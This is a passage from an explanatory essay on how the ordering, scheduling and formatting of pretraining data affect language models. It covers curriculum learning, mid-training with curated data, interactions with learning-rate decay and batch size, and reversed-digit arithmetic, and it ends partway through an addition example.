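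Other skills do appear to have a threshold. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied how models learn to compare two named things. In small models trained on controlled data, the ability did not emerge when examples of the task were too sparse. Among the OLMo-2 models, which trained on natural text, the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions learned it, but the 1-billion and 7-billion versions never did. The larger versions also trained on more text, so size may not be the only cause. Still, this is the best sign so far that a threshold can appear in a real corpus without anyone inserting a uniform block of data.

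In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare. Random subsampling would preserve that imbalance, because it discards common and rare facts at the same rate. Ye and colleagues instead use the training loss to choose which data to keep, to limit the number of facts and make their frequencies more equal.

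## Sorting training data from easy to hard

In the experiments with invented biographies, each source kept the same share of the training text throughout training. A developer can also keep the same documents and change only the order in which the model trains on them. A curriculum is a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard, as in school. Jeffrey Elman wrote about "the importance of starting small" in 1993, and Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues introduced curriculum learning under that name in 2009.

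A curriculum combines a difficulty score, which ranks the examples, with a pacing rule, which sets how quickly training moves to harder ones. For example, the score could be sentence length, and the pacing rule could spend a tenth or half of the run on the shortest sentences. On some artificial tasks, a model learns within a given number of steps only if the examples are in a good order. On web text, the gains are usually a few percentage points at most, and it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from the order.

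### Finding the hidden bits of a parity

The clearest case is parity, where the label for a string of bits is "odd" if a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and "even" otherwise. To learn the rule, a model has to find which bits are in the subset and how to combine them.

Suppose the subset has $k$ bits and each bit in the string is 1 with probability $p$, independently. If one of the relevant bits is 1, the label is odd with probability

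$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^{k-1}}{2}$$

and if an irrelevant bit is 1, the label is odd with probability

$$\frac{1 - (1-2p)^{k}}{2}$$

For a subset of ten bits, this gives:

| Chance that each bit is 1 | Odd labels when a relevant bit is 1 | Odd labels when an irrelevant bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 69.4% | 32.6% |
| 10% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| 25% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

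On dense inputs, where half the bits are ones, a single relevant bit can't be distinguished from an irrelevant one, because the ten relevant bits carry information about the label only when taken together. On sparse inputs, each relevant bit is informative by itself, because when it is on, the other nine are usually off.

Sparse inputs alone are not enough to learn the whole rule, though. At 5%, a model that answers "odd" whenever any relevant bit is on would be right about 92% of the time, but on dense inputs this shortcut does no better than guessing. So it makes sense to train on sparse inputs first, to find the relevant bits, and then on dense ones, to learn how to combine them.

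*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proved that this order can matter even when both learners have the same mixture of sparse and dense inputs. When a two-layer network trains on the sparse examples first, it learns parities over sufficiently many bits. Without the ordering, no fully connected network can learn them in the same number of steps, even if it is wider or deeper. This is likely because, if sparse inputs make up a tenth of every batch, the average gradient towards the relevant bits is about a tenth as strong, and random noise can hide it.

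The theorem assumes training with noisy gradient descent, which adds a little randomness to every update, and it doesn't hold for every mixture of inputs. It also concerns only the number of training steps, so a network trained in random order may still learn the parity eventually. Earlier proofs needed very large learning rates and covered only one step of training, whereas Abbe and colleagues allow ordinary learning rates. Language models are not fully connected networks, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

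### Repeating a random subset

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, varied how often training examples were repeated, without ranking them by difficulty. They trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, multiply in modular arithmetic (where only the remainder after division counts) and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix. They generated the examples with a program, so they could have used each one only once. For a fixed number of training steps, models trained on a smaller set of repeated examples did better than models trained on a larger set of examples used once each.

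Another method, "two-set training", repeats a small random subset often and samples the rest of the data normally. In a hypothetical run of 100 million examples, a quarter could come from a fixed set of 50,000, each appearing 500 times, and the rest could be fresh. Two-set training led to faster learning and better results, even though the repeated examples were chosen at random. This differs from pruning, which depends on choosing the right examples, and it seems to contradict the finding that repeated web text soon loses its value. One possible explanation is that repeated examples return before other updates have overwritten what the model learned from them. In small language models, rare tasks did not return soon enough to prevent this overwriting.

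Accuracy can also be misleading on the divisor task, because about 61% of random pairs of numbers have a greatest common divisor of 1, and about 94% have one between 1 and 10. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) reports that a model can reach 95% accuracy while predicting only a handful of divisors, so counting the divisors it has learned is a better test. Models did best on this task when small numbers were over-represented, with as many training numbers between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. This makes easy cases more frequent without putting them first, so some of the benefit of a curriculum may come from showing easy examples more often, regardless of order.

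### Sorting web pages

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models to test curricula on ordinary web text. Most had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The researchers scored each text's difficulty in six ways: compressibility, vocabulary variety (MTLD), Flesch readability, length, tokens per word, and how badly an existing language model predicts it. They combined each score with five orders: a strict sort, three pacing rules, and an "interleaved" order that goes from easy to hard ten times.

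The table shows how much sooner some of these runs reached the best accuracy of a randomly shuffled run, averaged over eight benchmarks. The last column expresses this as a compute multiplier.

| Score and order | Steps saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Length, strict sort | 27.5% | 1.4 |
| Vocabulary, linear pacing | 31.7% | 1.5 |
| Compression, linear pacing | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Compression, interleaved | 41.7% | 1.7 |

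Scoring 10 billion tokens took less than half an hour and cost under two dollars for each measure, so these multipliers need almost no correction for overhead. But Zhang and colleagues report savings of 18–45%, and the 45% figure comes from a run that reached only 99.5% of the baseline's best accuracy. Accuracy rises slowly late in training, so the last half per cent can take a large share of the steps.

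The advantage over random order was also largest early in training. With strict sorting, it had mostly narrowed by the end, when some curricula were only slightly ahead. Sorting pages by how badly a model predicts their text did worse in the later phases, probably because the "hardest" pages were often noisy.

A curriculum worked better as a warm-up. The researchers trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary, then on 10 billion new tokens in random order, and the results were up to 3.5% better than with random order throughout. The gain was about 3.1% after 100 billion tokens. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gained 2.1% and 2.0%, so the benefit didn't disappear with size, though these runs used different amounts of data.

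Two facts cast doubt on the baseline. The learning rate was fixed, so no model got the improvement that normally comes from decaying it. The random run also never exceeded the curriculum's first-phase accuracy, even with twice the data, which suggests that something other than a lack of data limited it. In addition, the tests were very hard for models of this size. One 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 19% on the harder part of ARC and 18% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing on both. Small differences in the average therefore come from only some of the tests.

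### Separating order from selection

Changing the pace often also changes how much of the data comes from each difficulty group. With ten groups, quadratic pacing takes about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest. The random baseline takes about a tenth from each, so a difference between the two runs could come from the harder mixture rather than the order.

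Stopping early has a similar effect. If a sorted run peaks before the end, its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) has not been trained on the hardest documents, so it comes from a filtered dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in three settings where accuracy peaked early. They took only the data used before the best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it.

The shuffled version beat the random baseline, so selection explains part of the gain. It did worse than the ordered version, which suggests that order also helps. This is the most informative experiment in the paper, but the researchers only plotted the result and didn't report how much of the gain came from selection and how much from order. The experiment also doesn't show whether the order would still help if both runs ended with a well-tuned decay.

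Another reason to be cautious about the readability results is that a high Flesch score means easy text. An ascending sort therefore goes from hard to easy unless the researcher reverses the scale first. The Flesch run began below the baseline and caught up steadily, roughly as one would expect if it had started with the hard text.

### What changes inside the model

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained much longer and used the same 300 billion tokens in every run. They used the Pythia architecture and The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on these blocks in four orders. One was random, and the others sorted the blocks by the age at which people learn the words in them, by word frequency and by the variety of verbs. For a 1-billion-parameter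 model, they used only the random and verb-variety orders.

To compare the training runs, the researchers recorded 14 properties of the weights at successive checkpoints. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence as a series of moves between a few hidden states. Runs with all four orders passed through the same sequence of states and differed mainly in how long they stayed in each. This suggests that a curriculum doesn't lead a model through new stages of learning. But the analysis used the runs of the 14-million-parameter model, and five states could easily be too few to capture subtler differences.

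The orders did affect stability in small models. In random order, the updates from different batches agreed less with one another for models up to 70 million parameters. Up to 160 million, the output layer also became dominated by a few directions late in training, and the loss started to rise again. The curricula avoided that late change, but the differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters. The narrowing also showed on some tests of grammar. These are accuracies on one type of question about sentences with "wh-" words such as "who":

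| Parameters | Random | Sorted by verb variety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4 | 54.6 | +12.2 |
| 31 million | 55.5 | 74.2 | +18.7 |
| 70 million | 63.9 | 77.5 | +13.6 |
| 160 million | 75.0 | 76.2 | +1.2 |
| 410 million | 83.7 | 82.2 | −1.5 |

This was one of the most favourable tests. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average. The small models had also trained on far more data than is usual for their size. At 14 million parameters, 300 billion tokens is over 21,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about ten in the nanochat runs. The orders looked similar after 10 to 60 billion tokens, so the stability gain seems to matter mainly when a model has trained well past the point where a developer would normally choose a larger one.

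Direction did matter in the one model where Elgaar and Amiri reversed the sort, which had 31 million parameters. Going from high to low verb variety lost the accuracy advantage of going from low to high. But difficulty may not explain even this result. The low end of the scale contained a lot of source code and markup, and the high end included lists of verbs, so sorting by the score also changed which sources the model saw at each stage. To separate the effects of difficulty and source, the researchers suggest sorting within each source or giving every stage the same mix of sources.

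### Going through the difficulty range more than once

A drawback of strict sorting is that by the time the model reaches the hard documents, it hasn't seen an easy one for a long time. In *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed "folding", which goes through the whole range of difficulty several times without repeating any document. Folding twelve documents ranked 1 to 12 three times gives the order 1, 4, 7, 10, then 2, 5, 8, 11, then 3, 6, 9, 12.

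Folding clearly beat a plain sort, though the gain was small in absolute terms. A 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens in random order averaged 36.37% on eight tests. Sorting the text by how badly a simple language model predicted it gave 36.43%, and folding the same ranking gave 37.08%. Folding with the researchers' own, more elaborate measure gave 38.08%, but that measure favours text that helps a model predict a small curated set of answers, so it reflects knowledge about good data as well as difficulty. The advantage of this last method over random order shrank from 1.7 points at 1 billion tokens to 1.4 at 10 billion and 0.8 at 50 billion.

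*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured the forgetting by tracking how well a model predicted the lowest-scoring tenth of the documents. When the data was strictly sorted, the model's predictions improved quickly during the first 30% of training and then got worse in the second half, but with three folds they stayed good to the end.

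Folding also causes abrupt jumps from the hardest documents back to the easiest, and reversing every second pass removes them. The team's final method, SAW, keeps an overall upward trend but zigzags near a few points in the sequence, and it can shuffle documents within small windows so that a batch is less uniform. On FineWeb-Edu, with 50 billion tokens, the average scores were:

| Parameters | Random | SAW | Gain |
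|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 40.5 | 43.1 | 2.6 |
| 470 million | 44.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 billion | 46.8 | 48.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 47.7 | 50.1 | 2.4 |

This is the best evidence for a substantial effect. The ordered 470-million-parameter model matched the random 1-billion-parameter one on the same number of tokens, which implies a multiplier of about 2. The gains don't grow with model size, contrary to the claim in the paper's opening figure, but they don't clearly shrink either. The researchers chose the settings on a much smaller run, so they didn't tune them to these results.

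The effect on loss looks smaller. The team extrapolated its fitted curves to models the size of GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B and found reductions of less than 1%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' simple scaling law, this is equivalent to roughly 1.2 times the compute, or more if much of the remaining loss is irreducible. The FineWeb-Edu results also come from ranking text by quality rather than difficulty, so some of the gain may come from ending training on good text, an effect that depends on how the learning rate decays.

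### Order in fine-tuning

Results for fine-tuning are similar, though they give stronger reason for caution about strict sorting. In *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained four models for two passes over mathematics and code, the first from easy to hard and the second in random order. Average scores were 1.6 to 4.3 points higher than with random order alone. The gain was 1.4 points in a separate run that continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on code.

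When Hu and colleagues sorted the data in both passes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.0 points lower than with random order, and Qwen-3-4B scored 6.5 points lower. They suspect that these models overfitted to part of the data. Sorting from hard to easy in the first pass also helped two of the four models slightly, so some of the small gains may not come from the easy-to-hard direction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Free-Recipe Limit* why results like these are easy to misread. They fine-tuned 12 base models on competition mathematics in 761 runs, varying, among other things, which of two skills came first. The largest effect of order was 6.2 percentage points, enough to pass their test for three random seeds. Two repeats of that experiment gave differences of +1.0 and −1.5 points. Doubling the training data, by contrast, reliably added about 4.6 points.

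A search over many orders makes this worse. If a researcher tests $m$ orders with no real difference between them, and each score has random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the best and the worst grows roughly as

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

so a longer search finds a more impressive winner even when there is nothing to find. Zhang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of score and order. With that many, the luckiest would on average come out about two standard deviations above the mean even if none of them helped. They did repeat six of their promising settings, and the gains held up on average, which makes pure luck an unlikely explanation.

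Chen and colleagues also found that the effect of order changed sign three times during a single run, so an order that does better at one training budget can do worse at another. They tested the order of skills within one subject rather than easy-to-hard sorting in pretraining, but a curriculum that mainly speeds up early learning has the same problem.

### Why text behaves differently from parity

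Order probably matters less for web text than for the parity task. A model training on dense bit strings gets almost no usable signal until it has found the whole subset, but a difficult web page still contains common words and ordinary grammar that the model can learn from immediately. A random batch also contains easy pages, so a shuffled run never starts with hard examples alone.

Easy and hard examples are also less closely related in text. Sparse bit strings reveal exactly the bits needed for the dense ones, but a page with a small vocabulary doesn't contain the particular facts or arguments that make a legal judgment hard. The available difficulty scores mostly measure surface properties, and sorting strictly by them can separate related subjects and make batches monotonous. The model may then forget the early material, and it gains little from having seen it first. This explanation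 is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested it directly.

The evidence for a large effect would be stronger if models learned a skill from natural text when the relevant examples came in a certain order, but failed to learn it from the same examples in random order, even with several times the compute. Short of that, a convincing test would sort by difficulty within each source, tune the learning-rate decay separately for each order and use several seeds. If the multiplier of about 2 from the SAW runs persisted with those controls in models well above 2 billion parameters, and also appeared in the loss on ordinary held-out text, ordering would belong with filtering among the changes that produce large gains.

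## Saving the best data for the end of training

Sorting web pages from lowest to highest quality, as in the SAW runs, puts the best text at the end of training. Most developers of large language models do something similar in two steps. They pretrain on ordinary web text for most of the run, then switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture, usually with more mathematics, code and reference works. This late phase is called mid-training, and many developers call it annealing when the learning rate falls at the same time. It can raise scores sharply with a few per cent of the training tokens or less. But the learning rate is usually close to its lowest when the best text arrives, and whether a particular order of data helps can depend entirely on when the learning rate falls.

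### Large gains from a short final phase

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's test of the idea on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Annealing the 8-billion-parameter model on practice questions from both sets improved its scores on the held-out questions by 24.0% for GSM8K and 6.4% for MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model improved only negligibly. Meta concluded that the larger model reasoned well enough not to need practice on a specific kind of question. Meta kept such practice questions out of the annealing data for the released models so that the benchmarks would still test general ability.

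Bilibili, a Chinese video company, ran a more controlled comparison for Index-1.9B, an open model with 1.9 billion parameters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two copies trained from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps each, with a falling learning rate. One copy trained on natural text with an increased share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and the other on the same mixture plus 7% instruction data (questions or requests with answers).

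| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC, harder part | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HellaSwag | 63.2 | 57.8 |

If the batches were the same size as in the main run, the instruction data came to about 14 billion tokens, or 0.5% of that run's 2.8 trillion. The drop in the HellaSwag score suggests that the model had mainly become better at answering exam-style questions. Li and colleagues published the comparison partly to warn how easily such data can inflate benchmark scores.

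The contribution of the late phase as a whole is harder to determine. Both copies improved sharply once it began, but the learning rate fell and the share of curated text rose at the same time. Scores had also jumped once before for no known reason. The model's MMLU score stayed near 26%, about the level of guessing, for the first trillion tokens, then rose to about 33% over the next 200 billion, although neither the data mixture nor the learning rate had changed. If the team had switched datasets at that point, people would probably have attributed the gain to the new data.

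### Why the model retains late data better

Later training partly overwrites what a model learned earlier. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured this by computing a finished model's loss on every batch it had trained on, in the original order. They call the result a training re-evaluation curve. The loss on early batches was about as high as on text the model had never seen, and the curve dipped later in training. The batches were random samples of the same text, so the curve would have been flat if the model had retained them all equally well.

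Part of the reason lies in AdamW, the usual program for updating a language model's parameters. At every step it shrinks all the parameters slightly, which is known as weight decay, and then adds the new update. If $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, the update from step $i$ has this weight in the final parameters after $T$ steps:

$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

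The factor $\eta_i\lambda$ reflects the update's initial size, and the product is the fraction left after the later steps. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, and each step at the peak learning rate shrinks the parameters by 0.5%. The table shows the weight of updates from different points in the run, as a percentage of the largest weight under the same schedule.

| Position in the run | Constant learning rate | Linear decay to zero |
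|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 44% |
| 50% | 8% | 99% |
| 80% | 37% | 67% |
| 90% | 61% | 36% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last data in a training run has the most influence if the learning rate is constant, but almost none if the rate decays to zero, because the final updates are so small. With decay to zero, data seen slightly past the middle of the run has the most influence.

The best place for good data is later than these weights imply. An old update also loses value because the rest of the parameters have changed since the model made it. Bergsma and colleagues account for this with a second factor. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, they predict the shape of the re-evaluation curve as

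$$1 - \sqrt{c(t)}\; t^{m}$$

where 1 means that the model has retained nothing. The exponent $m$ depends on the amount of training data per parameter and on how quickly weight decay erases old updates. In the example with decay to zero, $m = 5$ would put the lowest point about 91% of the way through the run. Bergsma and colleagues fitted their rule for $m$ on models with 111 million parameters, and the predicted shapes had a correlation of about 0.98 with the real curves for models up to 3.3 billion. A developer can therefore estimate the best position before starting a large run.

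To test the predictions, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of code-rich text. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The loss on code was always lowest when that text was at the dip in the curve. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position for the code-rich text was before the drop. The ordinary loss curve would have wrongly suggested that the final stretch was the most productive, because it fell quickly after the drop.

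This offers another explanation for the result with Llama 3 405B. In that model's final phase, the learning rate started at 1% of its peak and fell to zero over 40 million tokens. With 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three updates, too few for the model to learn much from any dataset. However, Meta gives the 40-million-token figure for annealing the released model. Bergsma and colleagues also apply it to the trial with practice questions, which may have run for longer. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model that already solves most of the problems also has less to gain.

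Placing the best data late works when the final phase is long enough. The developers of OLMo 2 13B used their best data for the last 5.7% of training, which matches the dip predicted for their schedule. The very end is still not ideal. When Bergsma and colleagues gave a fully trained 3.9-billion-parameter model another 18 billion tokens, 1.3 billion tokens of mathematics-rich text helped more in the middle of that extra training than at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. At the highest rate, though, the model ended up worse than before the extra training, even with the mathematics-rich text in the middle.

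### Sorting by quality while the learning rate falls

Without learning-rate decay, the model would learn more from late data, but training would be much less efficient. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with 80 tokens per parameter when its learning rate fell linearly to zero than with 200 when the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. Changing the schedule alone therefore gave a compute multiplier of at least 2.5, which is larger than most reported gains from reordering data.

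A smaller learning rate reduces the noise that each update picks up from the particular examples in its batch, but it also slows progress in the useful direction. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that this is why sorting text by quality has usually helped so little. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus, with the text either in random order or sorted from lowest to highest score on DCLM's quality classifier.

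With a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a clearly lower validation loss than random order. The advantage shrank as Luo and colleagues made the decay longer or deeper, and it became negligible under the strongest decay. The validation text came from a high-quality part of the same corpus, so a sorted run ends on text much like the test, which flatters it. Benchmark scores are a better check. These are averages over eight sets of questions:

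| Learning-rate schedule | Random order | Sorted by quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly over nearly the whole run. Warmup-stable-decay keeps it at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase. In the last row, Luo and colleagues kept the rate at its peak and averaged the parameters of the last six checkpoints. Noise pushes each checkpoint in a somewhat different direction, so averaging cancels much of the noise without making the updates smaller.

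The differences are small, and the cosine row doesn't fit the explanation well, since sorting should have helped least there. The pattern was clearer in a separate test that imitated mid-training, with lower-quality web text first and DCLM text later. Sorting each phase by quality left the average score at 47.49 with warmup-stable-decay, but raised it from 47.71 to 48.69 with a constant rate and averaging. Sorting only the second phase gave no improvement under the constant rate, so the order of the lower-quality text apparently matters too.

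The best result combined averaging with a milder learning-rate decay, to about a third of the peak. In the mid-training test, this scored about 1.7 points higher than random order with decay to nearly zero, which was close to the best setting for random order. The gain required no further data filtering.

### Mixing ordinary text back in

In mid-training, a developer has to decide whether to switch completely to the good data or keep some ordinary text in the mixture. Keeping some is known as replay. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on this question. Its main model has 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens from DCLM. The comparisons cover the next 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages.

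Within each comparison, the total compute and the number of mathematics tokens were fixed. Replay therefore meant introducing the mathematics earlier and spreading it over a longer period. If mathematics makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of all the tokens and a fraction $\gamma$ of the final stage, that stage has to start at

$$\tau = T\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the whole period. With a budget of 10%, a stage of pure mathematics takes up the last tenth of the period, and a half-and-half mixture takes up the last fifth.

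When the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, mixing ordinary text into the final stage (replay) gave the lowest loss on mathematical text at all three budgets. When the rate stayed constant, a final stage of pure mathematics was best at all three budgets. The same reversal appeared in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 sub-networks in each layer.

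The researchers then fixed the data schedule and varied when the learning rate began to decay. Their 19 sweeps covered both models, several budgets, and both sudden and gradual introductions of the good data. In every sweep, the best decay covered only the last 10–40% of the period that contained good data, beating both a constant rate and a decay that began when the good data arrived. For example, with the 630-million-parameter model and a 10% budget, pure mathematics fills the last 2.1 billion tokens. The rate should stay at its peak for the first 60% of these and fall over the last 0.8 billion or so.

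The percentages probably won't carry over to other models. With a sudden switch to good data, the best figure was 40% in the ordinary model and 20% in the mixture-of-experts model. When the share of mathematics instead rose gradually from zero, the best figures were half as large. But a gradual rise takes twice as long to use the same number of mathematics tokens, so the decay lasted about the same number of steps. This suggests the model needs a certain amount of training at a falling learning rate to remove noise, whether the good data is introduced suddenly or gradually.

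These results also concern only loss on text, mostly mathematical text, so they don't show whether the models became better at solving problems. When the learning rate was constant, or began to fall as the mathematical data was introduced, a lower loss on mathematics usually came with a higher loss on ordinary web text. A sudden switch also briefly disrupted how the mixture-of-experts model divided work among its sub-networks, but a gradual switch largely avoided this.

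### Why the ranking reverses

The researchers explain the reversal with a simplified model in which the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters, like the height of a point in a bowl. Both kinds of text train some of the parameters, but only mathematical text trains the others. Take one parameter of the second kind, which starts at a distance $\theta_0$ from its best value. Let $\lambda$ now stand for how steeply the loss rises on either side of that value, $\eta(t)$ for the learning rate and $\gamma(t)$ for the share of mathematics at time $t$. The total push from mathematical text after time $s$ is

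$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

and the expected loss from this parameter at the end of training is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta_0^2\, e^{-2\lambda R(0)} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}h\lambda\nu \int_0^T \eta(s)^2\, e^{-2\lambda R(s)}\,ds$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise in each update and $h$ is the time between updates. The first term is what remains of the starting error. The second adds up the noise from every step, each part reduced by the mathematical training that came after it.

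Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the whole period and mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens. With an invented value for the steepness ($\lambda = 50$, measuring time as a fraction of the period and the learning rate as a fraction of its peak), the first term gives:

| Mathematics in the final stage | When the stage starts | Average learning rate in the stage | Factor left in the first term |
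|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | last 10% | 5% of peak | 61% |
| 50% | last 20% | 10% of peak | 37% |
| 25% | last 40% | 20% of peak | 14% |
| 10% | at once | 50% of peak | 0.7% |

The model sees the same mathematical text in every row, but it barely has time to learn from that text when training ends with pure mathematics. With a constant learning rate, $R(0)$ would be the same in all four rows and the first term would not depend on timing.

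The schedules then differ only in the noise term, which is smallest when all the mathematics comes last. Ordinary text can't correct errors in a parameter that it doesn't train, but its updates still add noise to that parameter. A final stage of pure mathematics comes after almost all of this noise and can remove it. If the mathematics were spread evenly, half of it would come too early to correct any noise from the second half of the run.

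When the learning rate decays, there is a trade-off between the two terms. Moving some mathematics earlier gives it a higher learning rate and shrinks the first term, but leaves less mathematical training to remove later noise. With further assumptions, the researchers prove that the best schedule for a long run with decay throughout has three stages: ordinary text alone, a mixture with a rising share of mathematics, and mathematics alone. They also prove that when the mathematics budget is small and the run is long, the decay should begin after the switch to mathematics. A high rate at that point helps to clear the noise left by pretraining, and a short decay then removes most of what remains.

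The model leaves out a good deal. For example, ordinary text in the model disturbs what the parameters have learned about mathematics only by adding random noise, whereas in a real network it could also push those parameters in a consistently wrong direction. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the reversal than the theory.

### Using smaller batches for the good data

A developer can also get more out of good data by changing the batch size. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats good text as text with less noise. Large batches reduce noise by averaging, so cleaner text can be used in smaller batches, which give more updates from the same number of tokens. The paper's method reduces the batch size when the good data is introduced, keeps it low for a while, then raises it towards the end in place of learning-rate decay.

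They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, over 108 billion tokens of mid-training. Average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 2.98 points higher than with a cosine schedule. On a public mixture of mathematics and code, the method beat the best alternative by 3.27 points with a 600-million-parameter model and by 5.25 points with a mixture-of-experts model. All the methods compared used the same number of training tokens, but small batches use parallel hardware less efficiently, so the saving in machine time may be smaller. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method for mid-training because the dataset is small enough that the inefficiency matters little.

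Strong learning rate decay may also make models worse after fine-tuning, which the usual comparison doesn't measure. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when pretrained without decay. Developers fine-tune most models before releasing them, so the schedule that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best released model.

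### The same trick can look useless or valuable

While developing Index-1.9B, Li and colleagues trained models with either a cosine or a warmup-stable-decay learning-rate schedule, and either raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training or left it unchanged. Warmup-stable-decay with more curated data gave the best average score of the four combinations, 38.10. With the cosine schedule, raising the share of curated data slightly lowered the score.

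They suspect that a model needs time to adapt to a change of text, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for it to do so. The arithmetic supports this, since a cosine schedule has completed about 98% of its fall when the last tenth of training begins, while the other schedule is still at its peak. An ordinary comparison of schedules wouldn't have revealed the difference, because both finished with nearly the same loss when Li and colleagues trained a small model on an unchanged mixture. A team that always used cosine would have had no reason to try another schedule, and would reasonably have concluded that saving good data for the end doesn't work.

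A comparison can also overstate the benefit of sorting if the random-order baseline has no learning-rate decay, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of web-page curricula. In Luo and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate and averaging, sorting raised the score by 1.01 points, but the sorted model was only 0.39 points ahead of the best random-order model in the same table, which used decay. The smaller number is the fairer estimate of what a developer would gain by switching to that method.

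How well folding works, which means going through the range of scores several times, also depends on the learning rate schedule. Luo and colleagues found that under a cosine schedule, three folds gave a lower loss than a plain sort but a higher loss than random order. Under a constant learning rate, the plain sort was best. These results cast some doubt on the multiplier of about 2 from the SAW runs, which built on folding. However, SAW is a more elaborate method, and the FineWeb-Edu runs did not use DCLM's quality score.

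Tuning the learning rate schedule separately for each data order would make such comparisons fair, but it takes many more runs. A first step that takes less compute is to repeat a failed ordering experiment once, with the learning rate kept high until well after the good data arrives.

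## Rewriting the text: reversed digits and preserved formulas

Pruning, mixing and ordering leave the documents unchanged, but a developer can also change how the content is written, as Gu and colleagues did when they added short versions of their invented biographies. Researchers reversed the digits in the answers to sums, and a tiny transformer that had been getting about one sum in eight wrong learned to add almost perfectly. Google trained a model on web pages that still contained their formulas, and it scored far higher on a mathematics test than professional forecasters had expected. Only the digit-reversal experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the format.

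### Writing the last digit first

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers up to 999, with each digit as a separate token. In the plain format, an example reads `128+367=495`. In the reversed format, the answer starts with the ones digit and the example has a dollar sign at each end, so it reads `$128+367=594$`.

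A language model writes its answer from left to right. In the plain format it has to start with the hundreds digit, which can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 128 + 371 is 499 but 128 + 372 is 500, so a change in the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. In the reversed format, the model can add as people do on paper:

1. 8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
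2. 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so write 9 and carry nothing.
3. 1 + 3 = 4, so write 4.

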